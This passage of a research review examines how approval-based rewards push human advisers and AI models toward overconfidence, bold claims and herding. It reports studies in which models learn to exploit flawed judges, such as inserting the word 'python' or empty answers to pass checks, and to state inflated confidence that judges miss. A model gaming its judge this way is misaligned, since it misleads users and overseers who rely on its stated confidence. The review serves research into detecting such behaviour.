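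Evidence on career stage is mixed, so it doesn't settle which model of reputation is right. Chen and Jiang found less distortion early in analysts' careers, as Ottaviani and Sørensen's model would predict for people still learning how good they are. But according to Jegadeesh and Kim, Zitzewitz found that inexperienced analysts exaggerate more, which fits Prendergast and Stole's model of "impetuous youngsters".

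### Analysts who herd

Analysts also recommend stocks, on a scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy", and here Jegadeesh and Kim found herding. Recommendations can't be checked against a true grade, so they tested for it using share price reactions. Analysts who dislike standing out will move away from the consensus only when they have strong evidence, so investors who understand this should react more to such moves. They should react less if analysts like standing out.

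Across 49,255 changes in analysts' stock recommendations between 1993 and 2005, prices moved on the day by about 2% in the direction of the change. They moved a further 0.75 percentage points for each grade between the new recommendation and the consensus. This extra movement had not reversed six months later, so investors do not seem to have overreacted. Analysts herded more when downgrading and at large brokerages, and less when they already disagreed with one another. Their experience made no difference. The method is reliable only if investors read analysts correctly.

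The models offer one possible reason why analysts exaggerate in their forecasts but herd in their recommendations. An earnings forecast can be checked within months, when the company reports, whereas a "buy" recommendation has no set date on which it can be proved wrong. The reputation model predicts the most conformity when the truth never comes out. However, none of these studies tested that explanation, and some research finds herding in earnings forecasts too. Huang et al. estimate that more than 60% of analysts herd towards the consensus.

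*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses brokerage mergers as a natural experiment. In the game theory behind the study, adding forecasters narrows the spread of forecasts if each gains by staying close to the others, and widens it if each gains by differing from them. Evidence from the mergers suggested that analysts gain by staying close.

People who can see others' forecasts before submitting their own may also herd for reasons unrelated to reputation. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* examined forecasts for 1,317 quarterly earnings announcements. Users who viewed others' forecasts gave less weight to their own information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the average of all forecasts became less accurate because it left out some useful private information.

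### Confidence sells advice

Experiments on advice measure stated confidence directly, whereas analysts' forecasts do not show it. Wake Forest University (2001) describes a series of experiments in which college students read fictional advisers' estimates of the chances that 24 fictional stocks would rise. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser than the more cautious one.

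In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore had advisers try to sell their advice to other participants. In one experiment the advisers competed for customers, and in another each adviser had a single customer. Advisers were overconfident in both, and overconfidence helped them sell, but competition made them more overconfident. It did so even in a third experiment where some advisers were better than others. As in the forecasting contest, competition increased the distortion, but here the advisers exaggerated their certainty. The experiments do not show that they took more unusual positions.

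An adviser can apparently say "there is a 70% chance" without losing standing, provided he does not sound unsure of himself. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes experiments by Gaertig and Simmons, who separated an adviser's confidence in himself from the uncertainty of the advice. Participants preferred confident advisers, but they almost always rated advice given as a probability or a range at least as highly as a definite prediction.

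Audiences also differ in how they respond to confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation left little doubt.

### What happens when the errors come out

In most of these experiments, a confident adviser loses little by being wrong. Tenney and colleagues studied what happens when listeners learn of a mistake. In one of their experiments, as described by the British Psychological Society, people at first found the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about something they had done earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible. The paper, *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*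 (2007), concludes that an error does more damage to a witness who was sure of it. In a later pair of experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that people believed the witness whose confidence had matched the facts, and that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choice.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested the same idea with money at stake. They asked 184 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. An adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body then gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level. The researchers made some advisers confident (95% on average) and others hesitant (30%), and made each one either right or wrong on the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight after each of those five.

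On a five-point scale of credibility, confident advisers scored higher than hesitant ones when they were right (4.00 against 3.67) and lower when they were wrong (2.23 against 2.84). Participants also moved their estimates much further towards accurate advisers than inaccurate ones, regardless of how confident the advisers were.

A second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out if the adviser had been right. Some were told for free, some were never told, and some could buy the information before each photograph for one lottery ticket, half of what a perfect answer earned. The table shows how far participants moved toward the adviser's figure after hearing the advice, as an average share of the initial distance.

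| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The difference in the last row is small enough to be chance. But without feedback, people followed confident advisers much more closely, and it made no difference whether the advice was right.

When feedback was for sale, participants bought it only 22% of the time, and an adviser's confidence made them less likely to buy it. Out of five chances, they checked a confident adviser 0.63 times on average and a hesitant one 1.58 times. So when checking costs money, an overconfident adviser benefits in two ways: people believe him more, and they are less likely to find out when he is wrong.

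These results suggest that rewarding speakers for a judge's approval discourages overconfidence only if the judge learns which claims were true and holds confident errors against the speaker. A rater who compares two answers and never finds out which was correct is in the same position as the participants who got no feedback.

Seeing the results of advisers' predictions may not stop people from overrating the advisers. In three studies in *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking* (Leong and Zaki, 2017), participants watched advisers predict a stock's performance and saw the results. Participants still overrated the advisers' accuracy and bet on their predictions more than the record justified.

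Advisers may not respond to a penalty for overconfidence. Several researchers, including Tetlock, Radzevick and Moore, have argued that overconfident advice is common because clients don't hold advisers to account. In *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, Van Zant (2021) tested whether accountability would solve the problem. He recruited 216 people to make ten predictions about stocks, some privately and some as advisers to a client who could pay to see each prediction. Advisers earned a raffle ticket each time the client hired them. The client was an algorithm based on real participants' choices, which Van Zant designed to penalize overconfidence more than it rewarded it. After the first round, confidence in a correct prediction brought no reward, while each percentage point of confidence in a wrong one cut the odds of being hired next by 5%.

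Participants were 81% confident on average and right 53% of the time. Advisers were more overconfident than people predicting privately, and remained so in the tenth round. They may have found the penalty for errors hard to notice, because the client's choices were partly random. The results did not clearly show extra overconfidence among advisers whose clients had punished errors most consistently. A model in training goes through far more than ten rounds, so slow learning may be less of an obstacle.

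### Pundits and their followers

Sports pundits make predictions in public, and their followers can soon check them against the results. Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, collected over a billion Twitter posts around the 2012 baseball playoffs and extracted 1.6 million predictions. They classed a prediction as confident if it used a strong verb, such as saying that one team would "destroy" another, and as unconfident if it used a milder one, such as "beat". They then related each account's number of followers to its confidence and accuracy, controlling for the account's age and activity.

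For professionals, predicting every game correctly was associated with about 3.5% more followers, and being consistently confident with almost 17% more. For amateurs, the figures were 7% and almost 20%. Because amateurs are not selected by television networks, Smith and Wooten conclude that the public demands confidence.

The study is correlational, so lively writers may attract followers for other reasons and also happen to use strong verbs. Most accounts had built up their following before the playoffs began. The comparison is also biased against accuracy. ESPN's account made 27 predictions and got 41% right, and a record that short is largely luck. Followers could hardly have rewarded accuracy with so few predictions to judge it by, but they could see an account's style in a handful of posts. "Destroy" may also express a belief about the margin of victory rather than certainty about the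 winner.

Smith and Wooten also mention that some of the most famous pundits seem to be among the least accurate, according to sites such as Pundit Tracker, which records pundits' predictions. That too is only a correlation. Pundits might become famous by making bold predictions that turn out wrong, or fame might lead them to comment on subjects they know less about.

### Debaters who persuade themselves

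People who argue for a living may come to believe what they argue. Competitive debating can test this because organisers assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions. Debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes and then answered questions before speaking. Some questions concerned facts that would help one side, such as how many Britons saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. Others asked how likely each side was to win the parallel debates in other rooms, which measured debaters' confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. The researchers paid debaters for accuracy, using a proper scoring rule.

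Before the tournament began, the debaters who would defend the motion and those who would oppose it had the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, the defenders gave facts that favoured the motion a probability 7 percentage points higher than the opponents did. They also rated the motion's chances of winning in the other rooms 6 points higher. After an hour of hearing the other side, the gap in factual beliefs had narrowed to about 5 points and the gap in confidence had widened to about 8, but neither change was large enough to rule out chance.

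These effects are about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies, but raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 did not clearly reduce them. More experienced and successful debaters showed less bias about the facts but no less confidence in their side. The effects seem to arise partly because debaters worked harder to find arguments for their own side and then failed to allow for this when judging the case.

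In Van Zant's experiments, by contrast, advisers deliberately inflated their confidence, and self-deception did not explain it. The two findings are compatible, since debaters spend 15 minutes building a case, while Van Zant's advisers only had to state a probability. Experienced judges at the competitions gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs matched the side they had drawn, so debaters who persuade themselves may also be more likely to persuade a judge.

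## How a judge who misses errors makes bold claims pay

People who never learned whether their advisers were right tended to follow the confident ones. A judge in AI training often doesn't find out either, although a competent judge will notice some errors from the text alone. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the errors a judge misses change which claims are worth making.

Suppose a claim is true with probability p. The judge accepts every true claim and catches a false one with probability q. A rejection therefore requires both a false claim and an alert judge, so the chance of acceptance is

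1 − q(1 − p)

### Confidence that matches the verdict

A developer who rewards a model by the Brier score can expect honest probabilities if claims are scored against the truth. If they are scored against the judge's verdict, the model does best by reporting the chance that the judge will accept the claim. Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of being true (p = 0.6), and the judge accepts every true claim but catches only half of the false ones (q = 0.5). The chance of acceptance is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, so the best report is 80%. An honest report of 60% would worsen the model's expected Brier score by 0.04.

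The developer could not find this problem in the training records. The judge accepts 80% of the claims that the model makes with 80% confidence, so an expected calibration error (ECE) calculated from the verdicts would be zero, even though only 60% of those claims are true.

If a claim has probability p of being true and the judge catches an error with probability q, the best confidence to report exceeds p by (1 − p)(1 − q). This excess is largest for the claims least likely to be true. If the judge catches half of all errors, the best report is 95% for a claim with a 90% chance of being true, 65% for one with a 30% chance, and 50% for one that is certainly false.

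Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, study the general problem of scoring with an error-prone judge. They show that a developer who knows the judge's error rates can adjust the score so that honest reports score best again. But error rates change with the model that the judge is checking. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, and then check one another's solutions without an answer key. The checkers caught a smaller share of the errors when a stronger model had written the solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that this share fell from 68% to 17% in that study. For a claim with a 60% chance of being true, such a drop would raise the stated confidence that scores best from 73% to 93%.

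Real judges also reject true claims, which the simple model leaves out. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges in the same work rejected 49% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A judge who rejected half of all true claims and half of all false ones would have a 50% chance of accepting any claim. The best confidence to report would then always be 50%, which is too high for weak claims and too low for strong ones.

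### The price of a surprising claim

Most training on approval doesn't require the model to give probabilities. The model chooses what to say, and the judge accepts or rejects it. Suppose the model can make either a plain claim with a 90% chance of being true or a surprising one with a 30% chance. The judge may give an accepted surprising claim a higher reward because it seems more insightful. The table shows how many times larger that reward must be than the reward for an accepted plain claim before the model earns more on average by making the surprising one.

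| Errors caught | Plain claim accepted | Surprising claim accepted | Break-even worth | Break-even worth if the judge also rejects 40% of surprising claims on sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 30% | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 75% | 92.5% | 47.5% | 1.95 | 3.25 |
| 50% | 95% | 65% | 1.46 | 2.44 |
| 25% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 1.18 | 1.97 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.67 |

A reader who gains nothing from false claims would also prefer the surprising claim only if, when true, it were worth three times as much as the safer one. If false claims do harm, it would have to be worth even more. But with a judge who catches a quarter of errors, the model gains from making the surprising claim if it is worth just 1.18 times as much. Between those two thresholds, the model gains from a claim that serves the reader worse.

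If the judge gives no premium for surprise, the plain claim is at least as good in every row. Missed errors reduce the penalty for boldness, but a bold claim does better than a plain one only if the judge also values surprise for its own sake. Experiments are needed to find out whether real judges do.

The last column describes a judge who distrusts novelty. Rejecting 40% of surprising claims on sight raises the break-even worth from 1.18 to 1.97, about the same as for an open-minded judge who catches three quarters of errors. But of every 100 surprising claims, 30 are true, and this judge rejects 12 of those without considering them. A surprising claim with a 90% chance of being true would also have to be worth 67% more than an equally likely plain one to compete with it, so a model might leave out a well-supported discovery.

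### Random errors and errors that a model can repeat

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a reason for optimism about careless judges. They analyse a model that chooses between right and wrong answers while the judge makes random mistakes. Training still moves the model towards right answers as long as the judge accepts those more often than wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates mainly affects how fast the model learns. In the model above, the gap is 1 − (1 − q), or q, so catching any errors at all would be enough. When the researchers corrupted the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, it improved if the gap was positive and got worse if it was negative, as predicted.

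Their result compares answers that earn the same reward once accepted. If the judge catches a quarter of errors and accepted surprising claims earn over 33% more than plain ones, a surprising claim that the model rates as certainly false earns more on average than a plain claim it rates as certainly true.

The result also assumes that mistakes are random. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the pattern of a judge's errors matters more than their number. In one study they cite, a model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of its questions scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% for a model trained on clean rewards. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 86% to 0.6% because the model learned to include the word. Random errors would have given it no such pattern to learn. When the word worked only half the time, the model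 did not exploit it.

An average catch rate can therefore be misleading. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) lets the chance of a missed error vary from claim to claim. The judge almost never catches some of the errors that the model tends to make. Suppose a judge catches half of all errors. If each check were an independent coin toss, four checks would let through only 6% of false claims. If the judge always catches one half of the errors and never catches the other, four checks let through 50%, and training will favour the kind that gets through.

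Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026) tested which of a judge's flaws a model exploits first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with AI judges that sometimes accepted empty answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each kind of empty answer, they multiplied how often the model gave it before training by how often the judge accepted it. In the main experiment, the model exploited a flaw in 12 runs, and the first kind of empty answer it exploited was always the one with the highest product. Ranking the answers by the judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first one in only six of those runs.

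Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where a bogus answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward. The researchers also had to fine-tune the model to produce the flaws, because the original model had produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. If the same holds for claims, models should learn to exploit confident wording long before contrarian opinions, because they already write confidently and rarely oppose the consensus. Lyu and colleagues did not test either kind of claim.

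Imperfect judges can also work well in practice. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial tasks, using AI judges to mark each answer against a list of criteria. Models trained with one inexpensive judge, which the researchers singled out after seeing the results, scored on average one percentage point below the best in each comparison. A very weak judge left the smallest model worse than before training. However, three stronger AI judges gave the final scores. If they missed the same errors as the cheap judges, a false claim that got past all of them would have counted as an improvement.

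### Average reward contains no prize for being alone

In the forecasting contest that Marinovic and colleagues analysed, forecasters who are right must share the prize. Ordinary training optimises for the highest average reward and doesn't divide the reward between drafts, so two drafts that give the same right answer both earn it in full.

In the port example, when 100 historians split a prize, 30 of them end up blaming the toll. A model graded against an answer key on many such cases instead learns to blame the silt every time, because that scores 0.7 on average and blaming the toll scores 0.3. If the judge catches only a quarter of errors, the averages are 0.925 and 0.825, so the model still learns to blame the silt, but more slowly. It may well stop hedging, but it does not become contrarian.

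Rad and colleagues find an even stronger effect in their analysis: when several kinds of answer are correct, the one that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the rest. In practice, a penalty for drifting from the starting policy limits this. Some algorithms also rescale rewards within each group of answers, which can make a rare success count for more, but they still do not split the reward among answers that agree.

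### Choosing the best of many drafts

Selecting the best of several drafts works differently from training on average reward, because it ignores failures. Suppose a plain draft always scores 1, while a bold draft has a 10% chance of scoring 2 and otherwise scores 0. Bold drafts average 0.2, so training on average reward would eliminate them. But if a model writes 16 bold drafts and keeps the best, that draft has an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of scoring 2 and beating the plain draft.

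Those winning drafts could all be false. The odds would be the same if every bold claim were false and the judge caught 90% of them, giving full marks to the rest. The calculation assumes that the drafts make different claims, so that the judge has 16 separate chances to miss a false one.

Best-of-n sampling uses this kind of selection. A model writes n drafts, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If a quarter of the drafts are bold, with the scores above, the user sees a bold one 10% of the time with two drafts, 33% with 16 and 92% with 100. Choosing between a few drafts reduces boldness because a plain draft usually wins, but a larger set is more likely to include a rare bold draft that the judge overrates.

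Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured how selecting from many answers can lower accuracy. They had a small model write up to 512 answers to each problem and used a reward model to choose among them. On school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

Yu and colleagues' remedy resembles the judge who distrusts novelty. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtracted its prediction error from each score, so that unusual answers lost points. With this penalty, accuracy on school mathematics peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 answers. They call the method caution, the reverse of the "curiosity" bonuses that reward a system for visiting unfamiliar states. These problems have a single right answer,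 so the experiment gives little evidence of how much caution would hurt results where an unusual answer might be better.

In rejection sampling, the developer selects drafts and fine-tunes the model on them. The effect depends on the selection rule. If half the drafts make the plain claim from the table and half the surprising one, and the developer keeps every draft the judge accepts, the surprising claim's share falls from 50% to 25% with a perfect judge, but only to 46% with a judge who catches a quarter of errors. If the developer keeps only the top-scoring draft for each prompt, the best-of-n arithmetic applies, and each round of training can increase the share of drafts the judge overrates.

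Many leaderboards rank models by win rate, which counts how often a judge prefers a model's answers but not by how much. A model whose answers are slightly more appealing 60% of the time and disastrously wrong 40% of the time wins 60% of its comparisons. But variance alone does not raise a win rate, since a single bold draft from the earlier example would still lose to a plain one nine times out of ten.

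A race for first place rewards gambling on a bold answer. If 16 models answered one question and 15 gave plain answers, the last would have a 1 in 16 (6%) chance of the top spot with another plain answer and a 10% chance with a bold one. But a leaderboard averages over many questions. Over a thousand of them, the bold model's average would stay close to 0.2 and it would come last. The incentive remains only for gambles that affect all of a model's answers at once, such as a new style that judges may love or hate. A developer who tests many versions and enters only the best would select for such gambles.

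### Paying for difference

Some developers deliberately reward unusual answers, because ordinary training makes a model repeat itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, DARLING, in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier groups those that mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it.

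This multiplication can recreate the historians' contest. Suppose silt is 70% likely to be to blame and a toll 30%, and the model cannot tell which it was. An answer key sets the quality score, and a share x of the model's answers say silt. Answering silt then earns 0.7(1 − x) on average, and answering toll earns 0.3x. These are equal when x is 0.7, so the model ends up blaming the toll 30% of the time. If a judge who catches a quarter of errors set the score instead, the model would blame the toll 47% of the time. Without the diversity term, it would always blame silt.

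DARLING's results in mathematics show no such harm. Compared with ordinary training, it raised the chance that a single answer was right by 3.5 percentage points for a smaller model and 1.9 points for a larger one, averaged over four competitions. Solutions to a mathematics problem can use different methods and reach the same result, so a model can vary its solutions without guessing.

Open-ended requests had no answer key, so a reward model scored the quality of the answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, the smaller model's win rate on a standard test was 55.2%, up from 48.7% with ordinary training. In creative writing, its clearest advantages over rivals of similar rank were being "Interesting and Original" and avoiding cliché. But truth affected the reward only as far as the reward model could detect it. In one example, a user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and no reasoning.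 The original model answers "Amazon" all four times. After training, it names three brands and adds several lines of specific claims about each, including one about a three-year warranty.

The method in *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to splitting a prize. An AI judge groups a model's eight solutions by overall strategy. The method then divides each solution's credit by f^α, where f is the number of solutions using that strategy and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly sharing a strategy reduces credit. With α = 1, four correct solutions that use the same strategy each get a quarter of the credit.

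Yet this differs from the prize contest because wrong answers are penalised. Hu and colleagues apply the division after comparing each solution's reward with the group average, so a wrong solution normally has negative credit. Dividing by a positive number cannot turn an expected loss into an expected gain. The division even favours caution, since a rare mistake keeps its full penalty while a common one keeps only part of it. In the prize contest, a historian who is wrong alone loses no more than one who makes the same mistake as others.

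The method improved pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, in mathematics and physics, but only slightly in medicine. On four of 20 competition problems, the trained model found more of the known human strategies than the original model did, and on the rest it found equally many. But pass@k rewards giving different answers across attempts. In the port example, a model that answers silt once and toll once is certain to be right at least once, while a model that answers silt twice has only a 70% chance. A user who reads just one of the two answers would be better off with the second model.

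### Guards against false novelty

The easiest way to seem different is to change the wording. When Li and colleagues rewarded a model for unusual word sequences in mathematics instead of differences in meaning, it switched languages or commented on how hard the problem was, and it was slightly less accurate than with ordinary training. Their classifier and the strategy groups used by Hu and colleagues are meant to ignore such differences. *EliteReplay* (2026) avoids relying on an AI judge to compare solutions that have a formal structure. For computer programs, it compares syntax trees, which represent how the code is built, and counts the distinct strategies among the correct programs.

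A model can still invent false claims when the diversity bonus ignores wording, so recent methods also make the bonus depend on quality. *ExTra* (2026) rewards novelty only among correct solutions and calls this condition essential. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a reward model scores the answers, and an answer earns the bonus only if its score passes a threshold that varies with the prompt. There are also penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and bad formatting.

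Such a condition works only as well as the judge who applies it. A novelty bonus for accepted answers is the premium in the earlier table. The surprising claim, which has a 30% chance of being true, needs a bonus of 200% to beat the plain one if an answer key decides what is correct, but only 18% if the judge catches a quarter of errors.

The bonuses also measure unusualness differently. DARLING rewards a model for differing from its own other answers, so if most of those answers gave the toll as the cause, it would reward the conventional answer. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) instead measures how unlikely a solution would be to come from a frozen copy of the model, saved before reinforcement learning. This is closer to rewarding distance from a consensus, because the copy stays fixed while the new model's habits change. But that bonus goes only to solutions that a checker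 has verified as correct, and such a check is hard to reproduce for a question about a medieval port.

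## Whether raters and reward models favour confident wording

Training on approval can teach a model to overstate its confidence if judges give confident answers more credit than they deserve. Researchers can test whether judges do this by changing only how confident an answer sounds.

### Confidence scores attached at random

Leng and colleagues ran this test on RewardBench, a standard set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They told the reward model that each answer would carry a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached random scores from 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. Given two copies of the same answer, the reward model consistently gave a higher reward to the one with the high confidence score, even when the answer was the worse of the original pair. When the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse answer a high one, the worse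 answer received the higher reward much more often than it did without scores. A model trained with DPO, whose probabilities imply a reward for each answer, showed the same bias.

The effect on trained models is less clear. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their results for the two small models they trained, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, are mixed. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), which is lower when calibration is better, on six tests, with and without step-by-step reasoning. ECE fell in nine of the 12 comparisons for Llama and rose slightly in most of them for Mistral.

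A model's ECE can fall without the model becoming less confident. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On school mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, Llama's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Its average confidence was therefore close to 100% both before and after training, and its ECE fell only because it got more answers right.

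The prompts in ordinary PPO also never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had no scores to reward. A comparison run used the same biased reward model but asked for a score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Llama's ECE was higher in this run than with ordinary PPO in nine of 12 comparisons. On a test of common sense, its average confidence rose from about 94% to almost 100%, while its accuracy hardly changed. Llama's results are better evidence that a reward model's preference for confidence carries over to the model trained with it. Mistral's results, however, differed little between the two runs, and not always in the same direction.

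### Two repairs

Leng and colleagues tried two ways to remove the bias. One, called PPO-M, retrains the reward model on the answers with random scores attached, using the loss

−log σ(R(good, high) − R(good, low)) − log σ(R(bad, low) − R(bad, high))

The reward model thus learns to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers that they rejected.

The other, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. It deletes the confidence score, obtains a reward r for the bare answer, and compares r with a running average r̄ of recent rewards. The policy then receives

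r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where s is its stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer is one point better than average, full confidence adds a point and zero confidence takes one away. For an answer one point worse than average, the signs are reversed.

The table gives Llama's results on the common-sense test when it answered without reasoning first. The last column, AUC, is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the scores are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

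| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| PPO with confidence scores, biased reward model | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 |

Both repairs reduced ECE on most tests with little or no loss of accuracy, and the models did about as well as before on benchmarks of general conversation. But on this test the repairs mainly lowered confidence for right and wrong answers alike, and the scores were no better at distinguishing between them. On school mathematics without step-by-step reasoning, Llama got only about 10% of answers right, and its average confidence was still about 91% after PPO-C.

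Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C checks answers against known correct ones. PPO-M treats an answer as good if raters chose it, and PPO-C does so if the reward model scores it above average. A false answer that counts as good therefore still gets a higher reward when the model states it confidently. PPO-C's bonus is also linear in the stated confidence s, so the model always maximises it by reporting 0 or 1, rather than an intermediate value such as 0.7.

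### Newer reward models and hedged sentences

Reward models have improved since 2024, but *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias in five of them, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. The researchers tested wording instead of numbers, comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". All five models preferred wrong answers without the hedge to wrong answers with it. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

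Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each reward model's internal activations that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it. Afterwards, each reward model scored direct wording higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where it had ranked them wrongly. The reward models evidently contained some information about their own reliability, which the bias against hedging had hidden.

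### How human raters respond

Reward models learn from human choices, so the bias may begin with people. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined four preference datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Phrases that strengthen a claim, such as "I'm certain", appeared in 2.72% and 2.95%. If there were equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, raters would have chosen a text containing a hedge about 47% of the time and one containing a strengthener about 48%. The difference was clearer in direct comparisons, where raters preferred hedged texts 8% less often than strengthened ones and 9% less often than plain ones.

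The reward model penalised hedging much more heavily than the human raters did. For short answers naming a capital city, its average score was 4.03 for a plain statement, 0.82 for a strengthened one and −1.86 for a hedged one. Under the usual training formula, the probability of preferring one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores, so a gap of 5.89 points means choosing the plain answer over the hedged one 99.7% of the time. The human and reward model results are not directly comparable, because the answers about capitals differed only in wording, while real pairs of answers also differ in ways that matter more to raters. Still, a slight preference among human raters may become a strong one in the reward model.

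The hedges in this study were worth keeping because they marked answers that were more likely to be wrong. When the researchers asked nine models to express how certain they were, confidently worded answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%. In the GPT-3 family, the base and instruction-tuned models hedged more often than they used confident wording, and the RLHF version did the opposite. A survey, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), interprets the reward scores as a sign that human preference data are biased against uncertainty.

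Raters seemed to like assertiveness in an earlier study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The study used hidden instructions to make models answer either authoritatively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they did not. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers and another rated their assertiveness, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that assertiveness makes answers seem better or that good answers seem more assertive.

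The two studies are easier to reconcile when each tone is compared with the models' normal answers. Assertive answers scored only slightly higher than normal ones, while cautious answers scored lowest, so here too raters mostly penalised doubt. Neither study separates an uncertain tone from an uncertain claim. In Gaertig and Simmons's experiments, people accepted advice given as a probability as long as the adviser seemed confident, so raters might tolerate "there is a 30% chance that the toll was to blame" better than "I'm not sure".

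Hosking and colleagues also checked a sample of the answers themselves and found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive. By the researchers' count, cautious answers had fewer factual errors than normal ones, partly because they were shorter, yet crowdworkers reported more in them. In the earlier arithmetic, confident wording lowers the judge's catch rate, so it can be rewarded even when the judge doesn't care about style.

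The same paper found that Llama 2 13B, a model trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. The evidence is weak because the models also differed in size and training data.

### What reward models add to human preferences

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares people's and models' preferences on the same pairs of answers. GPT-4o rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

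Preference models (reward models and language models acting as judges) disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with it more than half the time. Across the five features, people's choices correlated weakly and negatively with the exaggerated feature (−0.12), while a strong reward model's choices correlated positively with it (+0.36).

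The reward models' training data explain some of this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. This small advantage may have reflected something else about those answers, such as more expert content, but a reward model can't separate the jargon from what came with it. Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon.

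Jargon and vagueness can make a writer seem to know more than they do, but they are not the same as confidence. A vague answer about the port might say, without hedging, that it suffered from "changing conditions and economic pressures", which is very likely to be true. Rewarding vagueness would steer a model away from both the toll theory and the silt theory. The study therefore shows that reward models can add preferences that people don't share, but it doesn't measure how much they add to the preference for confidence.

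### Readers in other languages

People who use a model's answers also respond to its wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants accepted English answers worded plainly or with certainty nearly 90% of the time, but preferred to look up about 90% of the hedged ones. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) extended this research to other languages in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They had three models answer 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt in each answer. They also showed bilingual speakers the openings of answers to hard geography questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up.

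The table shows how often strongly worded answers were wrong and how often people relied on strong wording. The researchers did not measure reliance in Mandarin.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
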